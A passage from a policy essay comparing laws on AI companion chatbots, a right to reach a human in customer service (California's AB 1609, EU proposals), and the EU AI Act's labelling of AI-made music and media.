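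No existing regime combines all of these. Australia's online safety code requires providers to assess risks, employ safety staff and report to a regulator every year, with fines of up to A$49.9 million, but it has few explicit rules about relationships. OpenAI has its own systems that move a severely distressed user to a less emotive model and can alert a child's parents. Fraser and colleagues consider this the most sophisticated attempt so far, but nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the company's policies or see how consistently it applies them.

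Their larger proposal is a general duty of care. Because a provider profits from its users' reliance, it would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their best interests. Suppose a company deletes a character overnight, and thousands of people lose a companion they have talked to every evening for two years. A general duty might have required the company to warn those users and make the change gradually, even though it had produced no harmful content and missed no reminder.

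Such a duty is hard to define. Fraser and colleagues note that Britain began with a broad duty for online platforms but ended up with specific rules that protect any company that follows them. They want to avoid that outcome, so companies could not satisfy the duty they propose just by following a checklist. Companies would often learn what the duty required only when a court or regulator judged them afterwards. Some would take more care, but others might turn away anyone who seemed fragile.

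### Crisis protocols and reminders

California and New York have both enacted modest laws on companion chatbots. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and New York's law took effect that November. SB 243, published as *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. This definition depends on what the system can do rather than what its maker intends, so California has already made the shift that Bernstein wants on this point.

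The two states treat general-purpose chatbots differently. California exempts bots "used only for" customer service, productivity and similar purposes. ChatGPT has other uses too, so the law appears to cover it. New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance, and it is unclear whether that exemption applies to ChatGPT. Fraser and colleagues would include ChatGPT, because several of the worst cases, including Adam Raine's, involved a general-purpose chatbot.

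Both laws require a company to detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis service. In California the company must also publish its protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it has made. That number will be hard to interpret because it rises when more users are in distress, when the company gains users, or when it gets better at spotting distress. The statute limits the report to the listed items, which do not include the number of users.

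New York requires a notice that the user is talking to a machine, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California requires the three-hourly notice, which also suggests a break, only for users whom the company knows to be minors. Adults there get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the bot was human. A 14-year-old who gives a false date of birth therefore counts as an adult unless the company knows the user's real age. A 14-year-old who chats for fifty minutes at a time, five times a day, may never see the three-hourly reminder. Fraser and colleagues think notices are worth having because they are cheap, but people can know that a companion is artificial and still grow attached to it.

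California's law lets anyone injured by a violation sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Fraser and colleagues describe New York's law as working the same way, but the attorney general enforces it and can seek up to $15,000 a day.

An earlier version of SB 243 also covered rewards delivered at unpredictable intervals (the technique that keeps people at slot machines) and any encouragement to use the chatbot more, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Every user would have received the three-hourly reminders, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Legislators removed the engagement clause and cut back the reminders, leaving a bill that deals mainly with missing guardrails. It passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

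### Duties about design

Legislators in other states have since taken up the part that California dropped. Washington's companion law of March 2026 prohibits manipulative engagement features. A Virginia bill proposed a duty of loyalty that would bar companies from putting engagement ahead of users' well-being. A North Carolina bill would forbid platforms to foster emotional dependence at all, without listing the features that do so. In Bernstein's survey of May 2026, crisis protocols and disclosure are the common requirements, and the newer proposals add rules on how a bot may hold a user's attention.

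In the United States, such rules must also withstand First Amendment challenges. Bernstein expects them to, because they regulate how a product functions rather than what it expresses, and because courts have so far declined to treat companion output as protected speech. Her distinction is convincing for features such as memory or autoplay, but less so for a bot that pleads with its user to stay, since the pleading consists entirely of words.

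Of the rules in force, China's go furthest. Its interim measures, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, took effect on July 15, 2026. One clause forbids providers to pander to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or addicted, "and" damage their relationships with real people. The "and" makes it unclear whether a regulator has to show all of these together. If so, a company could make users dependent without violating this clause, provided it didn't damage their relationships; if not, excessive pandering alone is a violation. A separate article forbids providers to make replacing social interaction or creating dependence a goal of their service.

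Regulators narrowed some of the December 2025 draft before issuing the final text and tightened other parts:

- The draft covered almost any human-like AI that interacted emotionally. The final measures cover only "continuous" emotional interaction and exclude customer service, question-answering and work assistants that don't provide it.
- Providers no longer have to let a human take over the conversation in extreme cases, though they must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide.
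- A ban on simulating relatives for elderly users disappeared, while a new clause forbids offering minors virtual relatives or partners.
- Fines and suspensions replaced a system that had relied mostly on warnings and orders to correct.

A provider must carry out a security assessment and send it to the authorities when it launches a companion service, adds companion functions, or passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This is closer to Bernstein's approval before sale than anything in America, though the provider assesses itself and the measures do not say it must wait for permission. App stores must check that the assessment exists.

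| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is AI | Known minors; adults only if otherwise misled | All users | All users, with pop-ups for those who show signs of overdependence |
| Timed reminder | Every three hours, for known minors | Every three hours | After two hours of continuous use |
| Response to a suicidal user | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service | Assistance, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
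| Rule against inducing dependence | None | None | Yes |
| Obstructing a user who wants to leave | No rule | No rule | Forbidden |
| Enforcement | Private lawsuits | Attorney general | Regulators, with fines of up to 200,000 yuan and suspension of the service |

The top fine under China's measures is less than $30,000, which is trivial for a large company, so the power to suspend the service matters more. The measures also reduce users' privacy. To detect extreme emotions or growing dependence, a provider has to analyse intimate conversations, and it also collects users' ages and emergency contacts and keeps network logs. Because the measures ban content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", the state requires providers to monitor these conversations for political offences as well as signs of despair.

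The European Union had no law specifically on companions when Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed its rules for the European Parliament in May. On September 17 the European Commission proposed one as part of the EU KIDS Act. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 of the act would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would apply to any companion or general conversational chatbot that minors can use. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small firms, keep monitoring them afterwards. A social network or game could not switch a chatbot on automatically or display it prominently to minors.

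Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal's text is milder. As Roeingh reads it, a chatbot may still be friendly and comforting if its design is unlikely to make a child dependent. The proposal is also a long way from being law. The Commission took comments until November 26, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, and the Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text.

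Article 14 would also stop a chatbot from using what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Companions seem to know their users largely because they retain these details. Memory can also protect a child, because a chatbot without a record of last night's suicidal message may treat today's silence as a good sign. The exception is meant for such cases, but a provider can't tell in advance which remarks will matter, so it would probably have to store far more than it is allowed to use.

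### Keeping minors away from companions

Some legislators doubt that companies can make companions safe for children and would keep children from using them. The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, proposed to bar minors from chatbots that simulate human relationships. A rival bill, the CHAT Act, would let minors use them with a parent's consent and require companies to notify the parent of certain conversations. Bernstein prefers a ban, because children get round parental controls and companies have little reason to enforce them. One advantage of requiring consent is that a parent may know whether a companion is helping an isolated 16-year-old or keeping him in his room. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

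California nearly adopted a rule of this kind in AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243. He feared that so broad a restriction would amount to a ban for minors.

European institutions disagree about whether to set a minimum age for AI companions. In November 2025 the European Parliament voted 483 to 82 for a non-binding resolution on protecting minors online (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025). The resolution calls for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks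 and video platforms, but would set design rules for chatbots and companions instead.

Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, asks whether that fits how children use AI. In a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, 40% of those aged 11 and 12 said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used AI, 14% confided in it. These findings give some support to the Commission's choice. An age limit on companion apps would not affect a child who confides in the chatbot she uses for homework, and an age limit on every chatbot would take away the homework help too. Design rules would reach that child, if providers can work out what the rules require. Both approaches depend on age checks to identify children.

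### When attachment becomes dependence

"Emotional dependence" is the hardest term in these laws to define. Fraser and colleagues warn that attachment to a chatbot is not an illness in itself, and that psychologists don't usually speak of dependency when a person relies on a friend in the same way. A girl who tells her best friend everything and is miserable when the friend goes on holiday is behaving normally. Defenders of the legal term have to explain how a chatbot is different. The best answer is probably that the company, unlike the friend, has a commercial reason to keep her miserable, but the company's motive doesn't help identify which users are dependent.

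Time spent with a companion chatbot is a poor measure of dependence because it does not show what the chatbot has displaced. A housebound woman might talk to hers for three hours a day and have started ringing her sister again, while a boy might talk to his for forty minutes a day and have stopped seeing his friends. A provider that judged dependence by time would flag the woman. It could learn about the boy's friendships only by asking him, and he might not tell the truth.

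A provider could properly test for dependence before release by running a randomised trial. It would give some volunteers the full companion and others a plain version without, for example, the pleas to stay. Over several months, it would ask both groups whether they had tried to cut down and failed, and how often they saw friends. If 2% of teenagers became dependent on the plain version and 3% on the full one, the trial would need about 3,800 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A large company can find that many users after launch, but a start-up would struggle to recruit them beforehand, and parents might reasonably object to an experiment testing whether their children become dependent.

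Even a perfect trial would not settle the legal meaning of "likely to create emotional dependencies". The phrase could mean that a typical child would become dependent or that some children foreseeably would. For example, a feature that raises the share of teenagers who become dependent from 2% to 3% is unlikely to affect any given child, but it would add 10,000 cases among a million teenage users. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

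Testing how the chatbot behaves is much easier. Roeingh's grey area includes a bot acting upset when a child leaves, presenting itself as irreplaceable or drawing the child away from other people. A provider can check for these behaviours in an afternoon by running thousands of simulated conversations in which a user says goodbye or mentions a plan to meet friends. An inspector can repeat the test, and nobody has to decide whether a particular child is dependent. China's rule against obstructing a user's exit already works this way.

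A list of forbidden behaviours would miss subtler designs, and companies would look for techniques it left out. Roeingh also notes that human-like warmth can come from how developers train a model, which Article 14 does not expressly address. A sensible law might therefore ban the listed behaviours outright and keep a general duty on dependence for monitoring after release, when the provider has enough users to measure dependence.

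### Adults who choose a companion

Most restrictions target children, partly because adults can object that their choice of company is nobody else's business. Fraser and colleagues call for regulation, but the research they review lends this objection some support. It finds that companions often add to human relationships instead of replacing them, that little evidence supports the stereotype of the socially inept user, and that some people find support in companions during bereavement or stress. Bernstein cites a study in which 3% of student users of the companion app Replika said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports, but lawmakers considering a ban would still have to take such users into account. Bernstein responds that companions may ease loneliness at first but deepen it with heavy use. Experiments are needed to settle whether this is true.

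The objection is strong against a ban for adults but weaker against most design duties. A widower who wants a companion that remembers his wife's name has chosen its memory and warmth. It is less clear that he has chosen a companion that makes him feel guilty whenever he goes to bed, and a rule against that would leave him everything he asked for. A broad ban on fostering dependence could take away the memory and warmth too, because a provider that feared liability might remove them. China's regulators seem to have seen this problem, since they dropped the ban on virtual relatives for the elderly and now encourage companionship services for them.

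A sudden rule could also harm people who already have a companion. When OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's emotional style, users protested and some described a sense of loss, and OpenAI later restored some of the warmth. Replika's users had reacted similarly to an earlier change. Fraser and colleagues count this distress as a harm in its own right and want restrictions to come gradually, with notice. Bernstein argues instead that every month of delay leaves more people attached and makes the eventual change more painful. Her argument supports acting early on a new product with few users, but it gives little reason to switch off an established one by remote update, which would grieve the people the recall was supposed to protect.

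## The case for a right to reach a human in customer service

A customer who has been charged twice didn't choose to deal with a chatbot, as the user of an AI companion did, and she usually wants someone who can reverse the extra charge. Campaigners for a right to a human would let companies keep their chatbots, as long as customers can reach a person instead.

### Who pays for the wait

A chatbot can be good for a company and bad for its customers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislators, argues that this happens because the company saves a wage while the customer spends time and patience on a problem that a person could have solved in five minutes.

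Suppose a human agent can settle a query in ten minutes, costing the company $6, while a chatbot takes 45 minutes and costs 50 cents. Using the chatbot saves the company $5.50 but takes 35 more minutes of the customer's time, worth nearly $12 if she values it at $20 an hour. Her loss is larger than the company's saving, but it doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

If a customer gives up on getting a $40 refund, the company keeps the $40. It may also record the conversation as a success, because call centres often track "containment", the share of conversations that a bot finishes without passing them to a human. A customer who closes the window in disgust counts as contained. Careful managers would check whether she rang back or took her business elsewhere, but they have little reason to if their bonuses depend on containment.

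The writer Cory Doctorow thinks that many companies want this result. In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (2026), he describes customer service at most large firms as a war of attrition against their own customers. He adds that bad service saves money only for firms that have "hostages, not customers", because a firm with close competitors loses the people it annoys.

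The condition is the most useful part of Doctorow's argument because it predicts where service should be worst. It also holds when firms mean no harm, since a firm whose customers don't leave may not notice how badly it serves them. Doctorow overstates the rest. Someone who wants a tracking number at midnight is probably glad to find a chatbot, though he says nobody ever has been.

He also thinks that human agents at such firms are often there to absorb anger, and must follow scripts that rarely lead to a solution. If so, a right to reach one is worth little unless the agent has the power to fix the customer's problem.

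### The union's two arguments

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that represents call-centre staff, sponsored California's new law through its western district. The union made one argument about customers and another about jobs in its letter to legislators, which is reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026).

The union says that chatbots fail to understand complicated problems, repeat scripted answers and leave people on hold, and that customers who can't get through may lose access to health care or other basic needs. It also says that unchecked use of these tools "risks displacing workers". The committee's staff add that many of the jobs at risk pay well and don't require a degree.

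The two arguments support the same bill today, but they would lead to different conclusions if chatbots improved. A bot that solved every problem in two minutes would leave customers with no complaint but would threaten call-centre workers' jobs. The customer argument also doesn't require the human to work in any particular place. A company can satisfy California's law with contractors in Manila, which doesn't protect union jobs in Sacramento.

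Nearly all the supporters listed in the legislature's records are unions, and none is a general consumer organisation. The unions' support helps explain why a bill about customers' time had such an organised campaign behind it, though it doesn't make the customers' complaint false.

### What California's law requires

Governor Newsom signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on September 28, 2026, along with bills on loud streaming adverts and other everyday annoyances, as *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The enacted text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, when they deal with customers whose account address is in California. Such a business must:

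- never present a customer service chatbot as human, and disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would probably be fooled;
- offer a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service, during its regular business hours;
- make a good-faith effort to connect a customer who asks within 15 minutes, or else to give her a specific appointment within one business day;
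- make a good-faith effort, once an agent has answered, to keep each hold under 15 minutes and all holds and queues under an hour in total;
- post its customer service phone number on its website, if it has one.

Regular hours include ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. The time limits don't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. Pharmacies have a separate option to return a call within one business hour.

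A business acts in good faith if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to comply with the law. It also escapes liability if an emergency, an outage or another unforeseen event beyond its control prevented it from complying. Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law, with a penalty of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

The law exempts hospitals, even for billing, and credit reporting agencies. It also exempts phone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's service rules. Doctorow calls the exempt industries the worst offenders and lists utilities and cable companies among them without qualification, but the law doesn't exempt electricity or gas companies, and a phone company loses its exemption if it breaks the regulator's rules. The cable industry's trade body was still opposing the bill in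 August, which suggests that its members weren't confident they would be exempt.

He is right about the credit agencies. People don't choose to have a file with one and can't move it to a competitor, so the agencies fit his description of a captor better than almost any business the law covers. The legislature chose which firms to cover by revenue, which is easy to measure, so the law includes large retailers with many competitors and misses some firms whose customers cannot switch.

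### One complaint, from Friday to Monday

Elena lives in Fresno. At 4:10 on a Friday afternoon she notices that a national furniture chain has charged her twice for a $340 desk, and she opens the chat window on its website.

The chain may call its chatbot Jamie, but the bot can't claim to be a person. If its manner would probably fool a reasonable customer, the chain must tell the customer that the bot is AI. When she types "agent", the chain must accept that as a request for a human, along with other commonly understood phrases. The law allows the bot to ask for her order number or try again to solve the problem, but the 15 minutes start when she asks for a human.

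The chain should either make a good-faith effort to connect Elena to a person by 4:25 or offer her an appointment, and it chooses which. If it is open Monday to Friday, one business day after her request is Monday afternoon, when she is at work.

She takes the call on Monday at 3:50. The agent puts her on hold for 12 minutes, then transfers her to the billing queue, where she waits another 14. Both waits are within the limits. A second agent reads her a statement that duplicate charges normally disappear within ten days, then ends the call. The chain has now met every requirement of AB 1609, which defines an agent as a natural person who provides customer service but does not require that person to be able to give a refund.

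If instead nobody rings on Monday, Elena can't sue under AB 1609, though she can complain to a prosecutor. The chain may reply that its booking system is sensible but failed on this occasion, which could well be a complete defence. Even if the prosecutor wins, the law gives Elena no share of the penalty. She would probably do better to dispute the second charge with her card company.

### How five minutes became fifteen

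Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January, promising to free Californians from "endless phone holds or frustrating AI chatbot loops" (Zbur, 2026). The first detailed draft, from March, was much stricter than the final law.

| | March draft | Version the Assembly passed in May | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Five minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment if the customer prefers | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
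| Holds | Five minutes each, ten in total | 15 minutes each, an hour in total | 15 minutes each, an hour in total |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day | A ten-hour period on business days | Ten hours over five days, or eight over seven |
| Phone line | Compulsory | Only an existing number must appear online | Only an existing number must appear online |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation, for a pattern or practice | $10,000 per violation | $5,000, then $10,000 per violation |

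The change to the appointment option weakened the bill more than raising the time limit from five minutes to fifteen. In the May version, customers could choose an appointment instead of waiting. The final text lets the company schedule one instead of answering, so a business that never connects anyone within 15 minutes can comply by booking every caller for the next day.

One change, however, made the bill stricter. The March draft penalized only companies with a pattern or practice of violations, while the enacted law allows a penalty for a first violation. The legislature also removed smart speakers from the definition of customer service chatbots, where the draft had oddly included them.

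About two dozen trade groups still opposed the bill in August, according to CalMatters. The Senate passed it by 29 votes to 9, and the Assembly approved the final version by 58 to 18. Software companies have begun to prepare. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handover to a human into their AI products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes it cheaper for Zendesk's clients to let customers reach a person, but it also gives Zendesk a financial incentive to build bots that finish conversations themselves, preferably by solving the customer's problem.

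### Narrower rules and a federal bill

California already had a rule of this kind for food delivery. Under AB 578, Contact Center Pipeline explains, automation can't be a customer's only option during an ongoing dispute about money, service or responsibility. That rule applies when customers most need a human, whereas AB 1609 gives the same right to someone who has lost $340 and someone asking when the shop closes.

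In 2025, two US senators proposed the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which reflects the union's jobs argument much more openly. It would require agents to disclose at once where they are and whether they are AI, and to transfer the customer to a call centre in the United States on request, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. These transfers might create jobs for American call-centre workers, but would do little for a customer who has already reached a competent person in Manila. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

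### Human contact in European law

In *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, Wilson reported for the Irish radio station Newstalk that "shoppers" would soon be able to ask for a person. The EU rule that fits this description, Directive 2023/2673, is much narrower. It covers financial services that people buy at a distance, such as a loan or an insurance policy taken out online, but not household goods such as a kettle. If the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot, the customer can ask for a human before signing, and afterwards "in justified cases".

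The same directive requires a withdrawal button for many kinds of online contracts, including ordinary purchases, which may explain how shoppers came to be mentioned. Its human-contact rule also differs from California's AB 1609 in timing. It helps a borrower understand a loan before he commits, when the lender already has a strong incentive to talk to him, while AB 1609 is mainly useful after the sale, when the company has the customer's money.

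The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms in the EU to give users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, but it sets no deadline for a reply. Before the Commission's latest proposal, Inside Privacy concluded that EU consumers still lacked a right to human contact that applied across all sectors.

Spain has gone further on its own with a customer service law that its parliament passed in December 2025. Large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy and telephones must let customers speak to a person on request and answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. The law gave companies a year to adapt. Its three-minute limit is stricter than the five minutes that Californian business groups called infeasible, but it lets companies take longer to answer some calls, which the March draft did not.

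### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that could extend the right to human contact well beyond finance. The Commission had listed the use of chatbots for customer service as a problem in a 2025 consultation (Lewis Silkin, 2025). Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, welcomed the proposal's right to a human contact person as tangible progress (SPÖ press release, 2026). How much the right helps will depend on which companies it binds and how long they may take to answer. California's experience suggests that lobbying will focus on the response time.

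Most of the Act concerns other things. European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without 27 national versions. It then adds new duties. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the main ones:

- Companies may not design online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could add to a blacklist of forbidden designs without new legislation.
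- Influencers must label each paid promotion as an advertisement or commercial collaboration.
- Advertisers may not target people by profiling if they know with reasonable certainty that they are minors, or by using sensitive data such as health records.
- Games must show the real price of items that players buy with virtual money.

The Act also covers addictive design, subscriptions and AI agents that act on a consumer's behalf, such as software that books flights. The rules on these agents don't address a company's own chatbot, because it doesn't act for the consumer. The ban on manipulative interfaces might apply to a chatbot that repeatedly fails to recognise requests for a human when a customer wants a refund.

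EU penalties could be far higher than California's. A breach of any of the new digital fairness duties would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for widespread infringements across the EU. For a business with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that AB 1609 covers, the fine could reach $30 million.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, think the Act's title understates its scope, since it also governs offline sales, and they want parts of the text clarified. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. A right to a human has the same weakness, because it helps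 only customers who know to ask. She also reports the Commission's estimate that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, a figure that includes the value of their lost time, which a company's accounts leave out. The Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the final law enters into force.

### Would deadlines make service worse?

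The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from eleven trade groups, criticized the March draft's deadlines as infeasible and dangerous. Its best example is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to move a pension. The agent has to verify the death, the caller's identity and the caller's legal authority, and an agent rushing to meet a deadline may send the money to a thief.

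The example was a good argument against a ten-minute cap on total hold time. It is a much weaker one against the enacted law, which allows an hour of holds, requires only a good-faith effort and does not limit the length of the conversation itself. The agent can also tell the executor which documents to send and arrange another call.

The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) argues that the five-minute rule would also require companies to employ enough people to meet peak demand and keep paying them when demand is low. Companies now use chatbots partly to handle those peaks.

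The deadline can change how many agents a company needs. For example, a call centre that normally receives 100 calls an hour, each taking an agent six minutes, needs ten agents to keep up. If 150 calls arrive in an hour one day, twelve agents will leave 30 callers waiting when the hour ends, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. Keeping that wait below five minutes would require fourteen agents. The longer limit therefore saves two salaries, and with the appointment option the company could manage with eleven or fewer agents by calling some people back the next day.

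The amendments thus resolved most of the objection, but in a way that hurts customers. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more. If customers act as they said they would, many will hang up before the wait reaches the legal limit, and the company will still save the cost of helping them.

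The industry coalition still opposed the bill after the June amendments, arguing that one timetable can't suit every industry and might stop companies from putting urgent calls first. A bank should answer a customer with a stolen card before one who dislikes the new app, and the final law allows this because the bank can book the second customer for the next day.

### Free services and compulsory phone lines

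InternetWorks, a trade association for online companies, complained that AB 1609 would treat a free app like a paid subscription. It argued that a company offering a chatbot to a few users might have to provide human support for all its users, and would fall back on help pages and forums instead. The Chamber's coalition also objected to the compulsory phone line, which it said would require each business to run dozens of call centres. It pointed out that phone calls are often a poor way to prove who owns an online account, and that recordings of them contain a lot of personal information.

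These objections to the March draft were sound, and legislators accepted them. A company that had no customer phone line on January 1, 2027 doesn't have to open one, and its human agents can work by chat. A company also can no longer avoid the law by scrapping its chatbot, because the duties apply to any business above the revenue threshold, whether or not it uses one.

The legislature may have exempted more than it meant to by excluding "services or parts of services" that offer a free option alongside the chance to pay. The exclusion plainly covers someone on the free tier of a music app. Read literally, it might also cover a subscriber who pays $12 a month for the same app, because the service offers a free option. A court could avoid that result by treating the paid tier as a separate part of the service. Until one does, companies that sell subscriptions have a reason to add a free tier,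 even if few customers want it.

### Who pays for the humans

The Chamber's coalition predicted "dramatic new costs", which companies would recover through higher prices or layoffs, and warned that some businesses would fail. It gave no estimate. Widespread failures seem unlikely, since the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million and lets them spread calls over the next business day. Higher prices are more plausible. Customers who never need help would then pay a little towards helping those who do, as they already do with returns and warranties.

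Doctorow replies that companies can avoid the expense by making fewer mistakes, and that a company with a good chatbot needn't worry because its customers will choose the bot. The first argument is glib, because even a well-run retailer will lose some parcels and confuse some customers. The second is a strong answer to anyone who expects AI to handle all customer service soon. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025 that AI support already "does not make mistakes". If customers come to agree, few will ask for a human and the right will cost companies very little.

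### Rewarding solutions instead of speed

The Reason Foundation would drop the deadlines and require companies to resolve customers' problems effectively, whether a person or a machine does it. This would address the problem in Elena's case, where the chain met every deadline and still kept her money. It would also let a company use a chatbot that is better than its staff.

Deciding what counts as resolved is difficult. The company will say that Elena's case was resolved when the second agent explained the ten-day wait, and its software will also mark a case as resolved when the customer gives up. A regulator could ask a sample of customers a week later whether they got what they were owed, or count how many had to contact the company again about the same problem. Either method would cost more than timing a queue, and some customers would report their case as unresolved because they didn't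 get a refund they were never owed.

Reason also noted that the March draft didn't require companies to record response times, so a prosecutor would have to build a case from customers' complaints. Zbur's January statement of intent had called for tracking mechanisms, but no later version included them. The draft did require companies to have a process for complaints about failing to reach a person, but the legislature removed that too. Both sides would have benefited from a requirement to log each request for a human, when it was answered and whether the customer came back within a week. The logs would show prosecutors which companies were missing the deadlines and provide the figures needed for a standard based on solutions.

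## The case for labelling AI-made music, film and writing

Someone can play a song for months without suspecting that AI made it, whereas a customer who gets no help from a chatbot notices the chatbot. In the summer of 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown attracted more than half a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its makers described it as a "synthetic music project". Most campaigners for labels would have let the songs stay up, but they object that nobody told listeners the music was AI-made.

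### Deception, pay and culture

Supporters of labels tend to treat three complaints as one. They say that unlabelled AI work deceives its audience, takes money and attention from human artists, and crowds out a culture worth protecting for its own sake. Labels help a lot with the deception and somewhat with artists' income, but they hardly protect the culture at all.

Deception matters because people care who made a work, even when they can't hear the difference. Milli Vanilli lost a Grammy in 1990 after their producer admitted that other people had sung on their records, although the records sounded the same as before. Spotify reports that its listeners dislike discovering that an artist who seemed human is an AI persona. A label corrects that mistake, and anyone who likes the song can still play it. This argument applies only when the audience is mistaken about who made the work, and people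 who fall asleep to synthetic rain sounds probably have no opinion about who made them.

Streaming services mostly pay out from a common pool in proportion to streams, so AI-generated tracks can reduce what human musicians earn. Suppose a service pays out €100 million in a month and fully AI-generated tracks get 2% of the streams, the middle of the range that Deezer reports. Their uploaders would collect €2 million. But Deezer pays no royalties on fraudulent streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*, and it estimates that up to 85% of streams of these tracks are fraudulent, which could leave as little as €300,000. Apple puts fully AI-generated music at less than 0.5% of listening, according to Alston (2026), *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*. For now, genuine listening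 to AI music seems to cost human musicians little, and labelling would not prevent fake plays.

Artists also object that AI companies trained their models on recordings without permission. Labelling AI music doesn't pay anyone for that use, and record companies are seeking payment through lawsuits and licences. In July 2026 the three major record companies and several independents proposed keeping a recording out of official charts unless it is substantially human-made and any AI service behind it is "properly authorised". These companies want to sell some AI music as well as restrict it. Mitch Glazier, head of the RIAA, the American record companies' trade body, called transparency "just the best way to have it both ways". In the RIAA's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program To Distinguish Generative AI* (2026), Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA welcomes labels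 but calls transparency "only the beginning", and asks for consent and fair compensation.

The cultural complaint can arise even when nobody is deceived. In September 2025 the producer Eline Van der Velden openly promoted Tilly Norwood as an AI-generated "actress". SAG-AFTRA objected that creativity should stay human-centred and that the makers had drawn on performers' work without permission or pay. A label would not have resolved either objection. People who want to protect human culture would still be unhappy if all AI songs were labelled and the public kept playing them. They need a stronger measure, such as a ban or public money for human artists, and they have to explain why the audience's taste shouldn't decide.

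### Who must mark what under Article 50

The European Union's main labelling rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, began to apply on August 2, 2026. They divide duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally.

Marta, a hypothetical web designer in Lisbon, prompts a music generator to make a pop song whose singer doesn't sound like any particular person. She invents a four-piece band called Northbound Kites, generates photographs of them, and writes a biography in which they meet at university. She then uploads the song to a streaming service to earn royalties. The generator's owner is the provider and Marta is the deployer. The streaming service is neither, because it only distributes what Marta made, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain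 AI systems* (2026). If she had made the song for fun and earned nothing, she would probably not be a deployer either.

**Paragraph 1** requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. The Commission judges what is obvious by the standard of an average person, but for deepfakes it takes account of children, elderly people and others who are easier to fool. It would make sense to take account of them for chatbots too, since the users who most need to be told that a companion is a machine are rarely average.

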